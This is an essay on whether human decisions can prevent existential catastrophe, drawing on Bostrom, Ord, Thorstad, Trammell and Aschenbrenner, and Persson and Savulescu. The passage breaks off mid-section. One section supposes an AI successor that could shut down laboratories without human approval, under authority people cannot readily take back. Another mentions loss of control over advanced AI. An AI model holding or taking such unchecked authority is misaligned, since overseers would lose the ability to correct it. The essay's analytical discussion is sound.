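# Can human decision-making reliably prevent existential catastrophe?

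## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In July 1945, physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, tested the first bomb in New Mexico. They had calculated that its heat was very unlikely to start a fusion reaction that would spread through the nitrogen in the whole atmosphere. They could not rule this out, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*), and if they had been wrong, nobody would have survived to try again.

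This report asks whether human decisions can reliably prevent an existential catastrophe, which is an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Existential risk is the probability of such an event, though writers also use the term for any danger that could cause one. The dangers usually cited are nuclear war, engineered pathogens, advanced AI and, much less probably, the impact of a very large asteroid. Per-century risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century if none has happened before. Prevention is reliable if people keep per-century risk low enough for long enough that humanity is likely to avoid such a catastrophe over the whole period. One good decision is not enough, because even a small risk adds up over many centuries.

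### Existential catastrophe

The standard definition of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten (one person, a region or group, or all of humankind) and by whether the victims can recover. He called a danger endurable if people can repair the damage or cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them permanently. A genocide that wipes out a people is local and terminal. A worldwide recession is global and endurable, and he classed a world war fought with conventional weapons the same way. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

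Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilization, and a world whose civilization survives in a terrible form it can never escape.

Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually go extinct for physical reasons whatever anyone decides, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is premature.

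In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive a nuclear war or a pandemic but are reduced to subsistence, and advanced civilization never returns. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, expects that survivors would eventually recover even from a complete collapse, and asks anyone who predicts a permanent one to explain why survivors would not rebuild. He suggests possible reasons, including the destruction of a resource needed for recovery and a discovery that cannot be erased and lets tiny groups bring civilization down again.

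A permanent loss of potential can also occur with civilization intact. Greaves gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, so that most future people live badly. Bostrom describes a rich, technologically mature future in which machines without conscious experience have replaced biological minds, so there is arguably nobody to enjoy the wealth.

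Nobody living through a collapse or a dictatorship could be certain that it was permanent. If a world dictatorship fell after fifty years, a definition based on actual results would imply that it was never an existential catastrophe, however hopeless it looked at the time. Greaves leans towards judging an event by how much it lowers the expected value of the future, though she doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument, and she thinks "loss of potential", properly understood, amounts to the same thing. She also notes that philosophers dispute whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. Studying whether humans can prevent extinction doesn't require settling that dispute.

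For prevention, the important difference between these outcomes and other disasters is that people cannot correct their mistakes afterwards. After Chernobyl, the influenza epidemics and both world wars, people could work out what had gone wrong and change their practices. Extinction would leave no one to learn from it, and after a permanent collapse or takeover, many people might understand the mistake exactly but would have lost the means to correct it.

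Not everyone accepts the definition. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so demotes historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category. Bostrom does say that an endurable disaster may still be horrible and unacceptable, but he also calls the worst past catastrophes "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, so the objection is understandable. The sociologist Steve Fuller, in an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, argues instead that the death of a large part of humanity is much likelier than the death of all of it, and that Bostrom's framing is too precautionary. Fuller may well be right about the odds, but people can learn from a disaster that kills half of humanity, so success in handling such disasters would not settle whether they can prevent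 one that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

### Why trial and error is unavailable

People learned much of what they know about safety by getting things wrong. When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the part or procedure that failed, and regulators then order changes to other aircraft of the type. Doctors also improved medicine by dropping treatments that harmed their patients. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based a theory of risk on this kind of learning. According to Contemporary Thinkers' profile *Aaron Wildavsky*, he held that most improvements in medicine, public health and product design came from trial and error, and that a government that mandates the safest practice now available also blocks safer ones that would come later.

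Trial and error works only if a failure leaves somebody who can study it and act on the findings, and if further trials can show whether the remedy worked. Ordinary accidents meet both requirements, so the requirements are easy to overlook. An existential catastrophe fails the first and therefore the second. Bostrom concludes that people cannot wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. They have to foresee new kinds of danger and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent them before any has struck. In 2013 he wrote that precautions must be "sufficiently right the first time", and he thinks few institutions can operate consistently at that level.

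In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argued that resilience, the capacity to recover from errors and improve through them, is usually the better strategy, but he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm outright. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already drawn this distinction in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, where they argued that people need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from but can react to those they could overcome. The disagreement is therefore over how many dangers are unrecoverable, and how much harm people do by treating a recoverable danger as unrecoverable.

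Bostrom's 2002 paper also claims that humans have evolved no biological or cultural mechanism for managing existential risks. He reasons that people formed their intuitions and customs by dealing with recurring dangers such as dangerous animals, hostile tribes, poisonous foods, epidemics and wars. In his view, there were no significant existential risks that anyone could do anything about before the middle of the twentieth century, so neither natural selection nor custom could have prepared people for them. He argues this from history and offers no measurements. Even if he is right, it follows only that people lack a purpose-built response, and they can handle some problems without one, as they do when they calculate orbits.

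The Manhattan Project also relied on calculation in place of experience. Wiescher and Langanke describe the reasoning in a secret report written the year after the Trinity test by the physicists Emil Konopinski and Edward Teller, with the technician Cloyd Marvin. Burning can spread through air only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air radiates it away, and they found that the losses always exceed the gains. They had assumed a generous probability of fusion. Experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured a smaller value in the 1950s, so the report had overstated the danger. In an interview reproduced in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, later said that Konopinski's work had settled the question, and that Enrico Fermi's well-known bet on whether the air would catch fire was a joke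 to relieve the tension.

The disaster had always been physically impossible, so the test was not a lucky escape. But J. Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, two leaders of the project, had agreed in 1942 that they needed further experiments to confirm this, and those experiments came years after the bomb. Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because people must decide on what they know at the time, and a danger they cannot yet rule out is a risk from their point of view.

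A reassuring calculation also carries a risk of its own, namely that it is wrong. Write $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the analysis according to which $X$ is extremely improbable. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A \text{ sound})\,P(A \text{ sound}) + P(X \mid A \text{ flawed})\,P(A \text{ flawed})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the analysis puts the danger at one in a billion, that one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious hidden flaw, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening if this one does. The risk from a flawed analysis is then one in a hundred thousand, about ten thousand times the figure in the analysis. Bostrom, who takes the point from work by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, concludes that most of the risk may lie in the chance that the scientists have made a mistake. Independent checking might reduce that risk, but calculating the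 original estimate to more decimal places would not.

People have other partial substitutes for experience. Impacts by small meteors help astronomers estimate how often large ones hit, though Bostrom says that most of the serious existential risks have no milder precedent. Organisations that run dangerous technology also rehearse failures that have never happened and study near misses, which are episodes that could have led to catastrophe but did not. Nuclear false alarms are the best-known examples. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists both practices among the things such organisations do, then raises the question of whether the organisation that consistently avoids serious accidents is "more chimera than reality".

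### Three levels of decision-making

"Human decision-making" covers at least three abilities. The first is individual judgement, which means estimating a danger and weighing it in proportion to what is at stake. The second is cooperation, in which people, firms or states make sacrifices that also benefit others. The third is building institutions that keep up precautions for decades while staff, governments and public moods change.

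Individuals, groups and institutions can each fail in a different way. Bostrom suspects that when a harm threatens the whole species, individuals suffer badly from scope neglect, the tendency to value preventing a harm with little regard to how many people it affects. Groups face a different problem because safety from extinction is a public good. Countries that do not pay for it still benefit, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. Even a world government would capture only a small part of the benefit, because most of those who gain have not yet been born and cannot pay for it. Bostrom also worries that officials in institutions will imitate foresight badly and use speculative dangers to justify aggression or an oppressive security bureaucracy, possibly raising the total risk.

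Sound individual judgement is not enough to produce cooperation. Bostrom remarks that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. A leader on either side could see the danger and still fear disarming alone. Cooperation is not enough to produce a lasting institution, because those who sign an agreement cannot make their successors keep it. Even a lasting institution may guard against the wrong danger. Bostrom expects that new money for research on existential risk would go disproportionately to minor dangers that established disciplines find easy to study, which would be a failure of judgement inside a working institution.

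Conversely, an agency that counts expected deaths by a fixed rule might correct for the scope neglect of everyone who works in it. How much cooperation people need also depends on the danger. Any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids alone, but an agreement to give up a dangerous technology may require every state's cooperation, since a single defector could undo the work of all the others. If a future discovery put mass destruction within reach of ordinary individuals, and no defence existed, even near-universal restraint among states would not be enough. A good record of preventing one danger is therefore weak evidence that people can prevent another.

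### Successors and handovers

If people cannot reliably protect themselves, they might let a successor do it. A successor is a system, institution or group of people that has the final say in protecting humanity, in place of today's human decision-makers. It could be an AI system that monitors every laboratory able to make a pandemic virus and can shut one down without anyone's approval. It could also be a world agency that controls all weapons-grade nuclear material and overrules national governments, or a generation whose parents used drugs or genetic changes to make them care more about strangers and the distant future, and who then hold the most important offices.

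Bostrom mentions a version of each, mostly as a development that might improve humanity's chances, but he doesn't propose a transfer of authority. He thinks the long trend towards larger political units may end in a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. He also expects superintelligent artificial advisers to help a mature civilization foresee danger, and he lists biological cognitive enhancement among the things that could help society recognise important truths.

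A handover is the act of giving a successor authority that people cannot readily take back. An AI system that forecasts outbreaks while a health minister decides what to do is giving advice, which does not count as a handover. Neither does a treaty that any state can leave on a few months' notice. The argument for making the transfer hard to reverse is that an authority people can dismiss at will protects them only as long as their own judgement holds, and that judgement is in doubt. But they would be using the same judgement to choose a successor, and could not readily correct a bad choice. Bostrom sees the danger in the political case, where coordination strong enough to monitor the entire world population could itself bring permanent stagnation under a repressive regime.

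A successor could take control from Homo sapiens, or even let the species die out, without the result meeting the definition of catastrophe. Greaves argues that replacement by enhanced humans or artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the replacements have the intelligence and the capacity for conscious experience that made humans matter. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes that Ord also wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. Many people will find this too permissive, because they think a successor that preserved intelligent life but let human beings die out would have failed at its task. A claim that some successor would protect "humanity" is therefore incomplete until its author says who that includes.

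### The kinds of evidence

We can use a mathematical model to calculate how low the risk must be for long survival, given the model's assumptions, but we need other evidence to estimate the actual risk. Arguments from evolution give us reason to expect certain weaknesses in human decision-making, but don't establish how large they are. Experimenters can measure the size of these weaknesses in individuals and groups, though only with modest stakes and consequences that end with the experiment. Forecasting tournaments identify people who predict short-term events well, but nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result. The records of near misses and of institutions cover real, high-stakes decisions, but they suffer from a selection effect: only survivors can examine them, and survivors have difficulty distinguishing a run of good luck from competence. Tests of AI systems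 show how a system answers in a constructed scenario, which may differ from what it would do with actual authority.

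## Mathematical models: how low the risk must be and what could lower it

### Survival over many centuries

Suppose that per-century risk stays at the same value $r$ for ever. Humanity then survives one century with probability $1-r$. Per-century risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet, so the chances multiply, and the probability of surviving $n$ centuries is

$$S_n = (1-r)^n$$

Ord's personal estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe up to 2100 is one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, which he does not predict, humanity would have a chance of $(5/6)^{10}$, or about 16%, of surviving ten such centuries, and less than half a per cent of surviving thirty.

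The same formula shows how low the risk must be to meet a chosen survival target. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, roughly a third of the time Homo sapiens has existed, $r$ must satisfy $(1-r)^{1000} = 0.9$, which gives a per-century risk of about 1 in 9,500, some 1,600 times lower than one in six.

Even that isn't low enough for ever, because $(1-r)^n$ shrinks towards zero for any fixed $r$ above zero. A falling risk can do better. If the risk is 10% this century and halves every century after that, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is

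$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{40}\right)\cdots \approx 0.81$$

Most of the loss comes early: the chance is already down to 83% after three centuries and barely moves afterwards.

The risk must also fall fast enough that the risks for all centuries add up to a finite total. Otherwise, the chance of lasting for ever is zero. For example, if the risk is 10% in the first century, half of 10% in the second, a third of 10% in the third and so on, it falls towards zero but the total grows without limit. Humanity then has a 47% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and a 24% chance of lasting a million, and the chance keeps falling towards zero.

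Ord calls the goal "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Because risk accumulates over time, a low constant risk is enough for a period of fixed length, but the risk has to keep falling if the future has no set end.

The formula also treats $r$ as known, so it underestimates the chance of long-term survival when people are unsure of $r$. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be one in three every century or zero. The average is again one in six, but the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 51% instead of 16%, because survival is certain if the risk is zero. A high estimate for this century therefore doesn't by itself show that long-term survival is very unlikely.

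### Why one safe century is not enough

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high existential risk lowers the value of reducing it, unless the danger is about to pass. Many other writers on existential risk believe that the danger is now high and conclude that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

He starts from a simple model of Ord's in which every century of human life has the same value $v$, the risk of extinction per century is a constant $r$, and extinction ends all value. The expected value of the future is then $v(1-r)/r$. At a risk of 20% per century, this equals the value of four centuries of human life, and at 0.1%, almost a thousand.

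Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by $fr$. Survival is worth $v/r$, which counts this century and the expected future after it. The action is therefore worth

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

and the risk has cancelled out. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, since greater danger gives the action more to prevent but also shortens the future that it saves. If people instead compare equal absolute cuts, say a tenth of a percentage point, the cut is worth a hundred times less at 20% than at 0.2%. Even a permanent cut does little for a pessimist: lowering a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century adds only five-ninths of $v$.

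A pessimist can avoid this result by assuming the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilizations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the technology to destroy themselves and learning to limit its use. Thorstad models this as $N$ centuries of high risk, followed by a much lower risk forever. The table below shows his values for an action that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth this century. The second column adds the chance of surviving the dangerous period if nobody lowers the risk.

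| Dangerous centuries | Chance of surviving them | Value if later risk is 1% | Value if later risk is 0.1% | Value if later risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 33% | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 11% | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |
| 50 | about 0.001% | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

In Thorstad's model, preventing existential catastrophe has very large value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. His algebra concerns the value of prevention and doesn't show that people are bad at it. But it gives a reason to judge human decision-making by whether it can end the danger. If a generation halves its own risk and changes nothing else, later generations are more likely to exist but still face the same risk.

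### Would growing wisdom end the danger?

Sagan blamed the danger on humanity's power having outgrown its wisdom, and Ord agrees. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has not yet learned prudence and patience, and he hopes that it can learn them as a whole even if individuals stay much as they are. Thorstad replies that neither author explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how it would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

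He tests the idea on unity. If a country with 5% of the world's population merged with all the others, the number of people whose safety its government had to consider would grow twentyfold. For India or China, each with more than 15%, it would grow less than sevenfold. He infers that unity could make existential risk reduction at most twenty times more important to the government of a country that large, which is far short of what is needed.

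This seems to miss much of what unity would do, because the size of a government's constituency measures its motive to pay for safety but not the dangers that rivalry creates. Two states that each fear a surprise attack can end up in a war that neither wants. A merger would remove the reason for that war, even if the new government cared little about the distant future.

His point about patience is harder to answer. Some countries have appointed commissioners for future generations or held citizens' assemblies on their behalf, and he accepts that such measures can lead governments to think further ahead. But voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are. Hoping that people will become wiser also just restates the question about human decision-making for now, because it offers no mechanism that anyone could check.

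### A model in which wealth buys safety

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically positive and may be high (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). One reason is that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. The risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Some economists believe pollution follows the same pattern as incomes grow.

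The model in the December 2024 version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), has two main variables. $A_t$ is the level of technology at time $t$, which is also the most that people could consume, and it grows at a constant rate. $x_t$ is the share of that potential consumption that they keep, so actual consumption is $C_t = A_t x_t$. They sacrifice the rest for safety, for instance by banning a profitable but dangerous process or by paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of a man-made catastrophe per unit of time, is

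$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta} A_t^{\alpha} x_t^{\beta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ sets the overall scale. The exponent $\alpha$ is positive, so better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. $\beta$ measures how strongly sacrifices reduce the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, which means that a society could always lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. Without that assumption, nothing short of giving up consumption altogether would avert catastrophe in the long run.

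A planner then chooses $x_t$ to maximise people's expected utility over time, giving less weight to later years. The number $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, doubling people's consumption makes one more unit worth about 65% less to them.

While people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them, so the planner gives up none of it for safety and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are richer, extra consumption adds little to their welfare, and they have a better future to lose. The planner then starts to give up consumption for safety, and under the right conditions the hazard falls.

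Those conditions depend on $\gamma$. If it is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely. If it is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow to give humanity that chance. If it is below 1, people keep valuing extra consumption so much that the hazard settles at a positive level, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

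In one illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set growth at 2% a year, $\gamma$ at 1.5, $\alpha$ at 1, $\beta$ at 2 and today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. The hazard then peaks roughly 25 years from now, and even with ideal policy, humanity's chance of surviving for ever is only about 65%. Their formulas also imply that the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, while the share of potential consumption that people keep falls by 1.2% a year. After a century of this, the share would be less than a third of what it was at the start. Consumption would still grow by 0.8% a year, but safety would absorb most of what the economy could produce. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this greatly understates the relevant sacrifices because it leaves out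 the cost of regulation. Even with a generous correction, the total would be far below what the model eventually requires.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020, for treating consumption as the main source of danger when most pessimists worry about technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the newer model escapes this criticism because its hazard depends directly on technology. Thorstad also objected that safety research can create dangers of its own, which still has some force because sacrifices for safety always reduce the hazard in the newer formula. For example, equipment for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth, and Ord considers that a reason against developing it.

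The most important assumption here is good policy. In the model, a single planner with no rivals weighs the costs and benefits correctly and then carries out the best plan. In reality, safety is a public good that countries prefer to leave to one another, and elections reward quick results. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their conclusion may weaken or even reverse if policy is bad enough, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present policy is far from optimal even by ordinary economic standards. The model shows that growing wealth would help competent decision-makers prevent a catastrophe, but it can't be evidence that people will prevent one, because it assumes their competence, which is in doubt.

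### Whether slowing down helps

Part of the case for growth does not depend on a planner. If each level of technology carries a fixed hazard for as long as people remain at it, faster progress reduces the time spent at dangerous levels. A permanent halt would keep the current hazard in place for ever, so catastrophe would eventually be certain. In the illustration above, a sudden leap of ten years' progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

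Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. If the pace at which safety measures improve doesn't depend on how fast technology advances, a slow enough advance leaves the total risk finite, while a faster one can make it infinite and reduce the chance of survival to zero. This is somewhat like a government taking twenty years to write rules for a new kind of laboratory, however quickly the laboratories multiply.

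Risk may also come from developing a technology, as it did when physicists tested the first atomic bomb. If this were the only risk, a complete halt would be safest, and the effect of going faster would be ambiguous. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes a passage from the December 2025 version on this point. If running more experiments at once raises the danger more than proportionally, faster growth increases the risk from development, and the safest growth rate may be finite, though it is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

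*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who expect extinction have less reason to invest in the distant future, so a greater danger weakens their incentive to prevent it. In Thorstad's simple model, too, a high risk makes the future worth less. *The Paradox of Doom* proposes binding international agreements as a remedy, but states would have to overcome the same short-sightedness to sign them.

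### Inventions that nobody can take back

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a society can always lower its risk by spending more to do so. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers inventions whose risk the world, as now organised, might be unable to lower that way. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

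He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with many pursuing their own interests and a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

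Bostrom then sorts the ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

- Mass destruction becomes easy (Type 1). He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If a billion people could do this and only one in ten million wanted to, a hundred people would.
- Powerful actors gain from using destructive force (Type 2a). If submarines carrying nuclear missiles were easy to track, a country that struck first might escape retaliation, and each side would fear waiting.
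- Many people each do a little harm that adds up to devastation (Type 2b). His example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.
- A technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead because they misjudge it (Type 0).

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 shows how the last of these could happen. American scientists expected a thermonuclear bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. They had assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

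He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. That is far short of an existential catastrophe. The hypothesis could be true of a world that always recovers, so it does not by itself imply that existential risk is high. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but does not focus on it.

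Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His claim that people have avoided a black ball by luck and not by care can be challenged, because an urn with no black balls would produce the same history. The selection effect makes that history even weaker evidence.

The wording also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a dangerous technology arrives and civilization survives, a defender can say that the world must have left the default condition "sufficiently". To make the hypothesis testable, proponents would have to specify in advance which technology is dangerous and how much policing or cooperation would be enough.

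The urn also suggests that each invention has a fixed colour, but an invention's danger often depends on what else people have invented. An engineered virus is a smaller threat to a society that can detect it within days and make a vaccine within weeks. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close when an affordable defence appears, so he and his critics may disagree mainly about whether defences will arrive in time. Critics can also object that his two main remedies, global surveillance and stronger world government, would create grave dangers of their own.

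### When one mistaken actor is enough

The person who releases a black ball need not want to destroy anything. Suppose that 100 laboratories can each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus. Publication would do more harm than good, and every laboratory wants to do the right thing, but each has a 1% chance of misjudging the matter and publishing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

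$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. Writers on existential risk call this the unilateralist's curse. It is the survival formula again, with laboratories in place of centuries. The most optimistic laboratory decides for everybody, and in a large group the most optimistic member is likely to be wrong by a wide margin. With 500 laboratories the chance exceeds 99%. To keep it down to 1% with 100 laboratories, each would have to be so careful that it erred only about once in 10,000 such decisions.

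This result assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same adviser and always made the same mistake, the chance would be 1% however many there were. Real laboratories share textbooks and talk to one another, so their errors probably overlap, and the true figure for 100 of them would be between 1% and 63%. They could agree that nobody publishes until most of them approve, which would make a wrong decision very unlikely if their errors were independent. Requiring everyone to approve would be too strict, because one overcautious laboratory could block useful research.

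A group of sensible, well-meaning actors can thus be dangerous even if each is 99% reliable. Better individual judgement helps, but an agreement about who decides can help far more, provided everyone able to act keeps to it.

### Which inputs are measured

The best-supported number in these models is for the risk from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural existential risk is below 1 in 870,000 per year, based on very long records of natural catastrophes and on how long mammal species usually last. That is at most about 1 in 8,700 per century. A 90% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries allows a total risk of only 1 in 9,500 per century, so natural risk at its upper limit would exceed that on its own, though the actual risk may be much lower. The estimate doesn't cover man-made risk, for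 which no comparable record exists.

The growth model uses both measured and assumed inputs. Economists have estimated growth rates and $\gamma$ from real behaviour, and 1.5 is a central value for $\gamma$. But those estimates come from people at ordinary levels of wealth, not from a society many times richer that is deciding how much to spend on survival. For today's hazard, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1% a year, from Nicholas Stern's review of climate policy. They choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ partly to make the graph easy to read.

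If $\beta$ were 1.2 instead of 2, with the other exponents unchanged, the hazard would eventually halve about every 590 years instead of every 170. The formula for the hazard is also an assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) replaces an earlier formula with two more conservative ones. In one, the hazard rises only with the logarithm of consumption, and in the other it never exceeds a fixed limit.

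Thorstad chose the 20% risk as an example of a pessimistic view. The lengths and later risks in his table are assumptions, as is the 1% error rate in the unilateralist's curse. Nobody knows how many black balls the urn contains, if any.

Perhaps the most important unknown is how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies the danger that people irreversibly lose control of advanced AI, and notes that nobody has measured this effect. In his numerical scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Safety research must then cut the hazard of the final system by a factor of about 57. Gan sets the productivity of that research by fitting it to other people's judgements. If the true productivity is less than 57% of his figure, the regulator cannot keep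 both promises under any policy.

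## Arguments from evolution and moral psychology

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model weighs distant dangers correctly and acts on the result. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that real people's moral dispositions are inadequate for this because they evolved for life in small groups. They want scientists to look for biomedical ways to change these dispositions.

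### The argument of *Unfit for the Future*

Persson and Savulescu are most worried about "ultimate harm", which makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. This is an extreme kind of existential catastrophe, since not even animals would have lives worth living afterwards. Their argument, as they make it in the book and defend it in later papers, runs roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
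2. Technology is giving more and more people the power to do ultimate harm.
3. In a huge population, a few people will be malicious or careless enough to misuse that power, and most of the others will not make the sacrifices that prevention requires.
4. These failings come from dispositions that evolved when people lived in small groups and could affect only their immediate surroundings and the near future.
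5. Moral education has improved people far more slowly than science has improved their weapons.
6. People should therefore look for biomedical means of strengthening moral motivation, and use them alongside education and political reform.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), Persson and Savulescu defend the first premise by noting that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get a chance to save as many. Saving a life requires being present when something threatens it and being able to remove the threat, whereas killing requires removing only one of the many conditions that keep a person alive. The bioethicist John Harris calls the premise "manifestly absurd" and cites smallpox vaccination, which prevents deaths permanently. Persson and Savulescu reply that the World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every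 country to eradicate smallpox, while attackers could start a global epidemic much faster by releasing stored virus in major airports.

They also claim that killing would do more harm than saving does good even if both were equally easy, because a rescue is only one of countless things a person needs for a good future. This doesn't fit their own definition of a benefit as making someone better off than they would otherwise have been. If a lifeguard's rescue gives a swimmer forty more years of life, the benefit is those forty years, which is also what a murderer would have taken. The first premise still holds without this claim, because stopping one attack on civilization doesn't stop the next, and a single successful attack would be enough.

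The second premise is Persson and Savulescu's forecast that perhaps millions of people will gain the power to do ultimate harm this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Their detailed examples are smaller: radioactive bombs in twenty large cities, or the release of smallpox, which killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. Either would be appalling, but would very probably leave survivors who could learn from it. They also rely heavily on the slow response to climate change and global poverty, which is evidence that people resist sacrifice, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to a danger to their own survival.

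### How each disposition could weaken prevention

In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) call several dispositions "hard-wired", meaning that they have a genetic basis and appear under normal social conditions.

People care more about what happens soon than about what happens later, even when only their own interests are at stake. This bias towards the near future probably helped our ancestors, whose most urgent threats were usually the nearest. But it can also lead a finance minister to close a vaccine factory, because closing it saves money at once and the country may not need it for thirty years.

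Altruism is also strongest towards family and friends, weaker towards people we deal with regularly, and very weak towards strangers. A government that shares this pattern may accept a weapon that makes its own citizens slightly safer and everyone else much less safe.

Sympathy doesn't grow with the number of victims either, and it responds more to a person in front of us than to a description of many. Before an existential catastrophe happens, all of its victims are statistics. (Psychologists have measured this scope neglect in experiments.)

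People also feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow. Persson and Savulescu suggest that this is because our sense of responsibility follows causation. An official who approves a vaccine that injures a hundred people may feel worse than one whose delay lets a thousand die. This sense of responsibility weakens when many people cause a harm together. If a hundred laboratories each add slightly to a risk, the staff of each can feel almost no responsibility for the total.

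Finally, people are inclined to return favours and punish cheaters. This tendency helps sustain treaties, but it can also wreck them, because one suspected violation may provoke another. After a nuclear strike, a leader might retaliate out of anger even if doing so would save nobody.

These dispositions matter more for some dangers than for others. A nuclear war this year would kill many leaders' own children, so even a leader who cared only about the near future and his own family would have a strong reason to prevent it. If Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 is right, most young people also have a large personal stake in prevention. The bias towards the near future and the limits of altruism therefore best explain the neglect of dangers that are slow or that threaten people not yet born. An accidental war between two frightened governments needs other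 explanations, such as rivalry and bad information.

### Does a small-group past make people unfit now?

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait is poorly suited to an environment that differs from the one in which it evolved. A taste for sugar, for example, was useful when sugar was scarce but is harmful now that sugar is plentiful. Persson and Savulescu apply this idea to morality.

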